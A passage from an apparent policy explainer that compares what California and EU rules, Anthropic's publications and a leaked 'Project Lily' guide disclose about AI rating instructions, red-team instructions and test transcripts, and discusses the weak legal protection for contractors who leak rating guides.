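| Rating instructions | Nothing specific | Nothing specific, though authorities may be able to ask | The 16 principles in *Constitutional AI* | Parts of the Project Lily guides |
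| Red-team instructions | Nothing specific | A description of adversarial testing (EU, most advanced models) | Anthropic's 2022 instructions | |
| Test transcripts | Only summaries of results (California) | Five random samples per evaluation (EU Code) | Most of Anthropic's 2022 attacks | |

The leaked details of Project Lily are more specific about a current product than the other records here. But a leak contains only what the source could copy, so it may omit later versions of a guide. Outsiders also can't tell how much the ratings counted in training.

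Contractors who leak such guides also have little legal protection. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, which excludes most people who rate answers for an outside firm. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. EU law can protect contractors as well as employees, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law, and keeping a rating guide secret doesn't by itself breach the AI Act.
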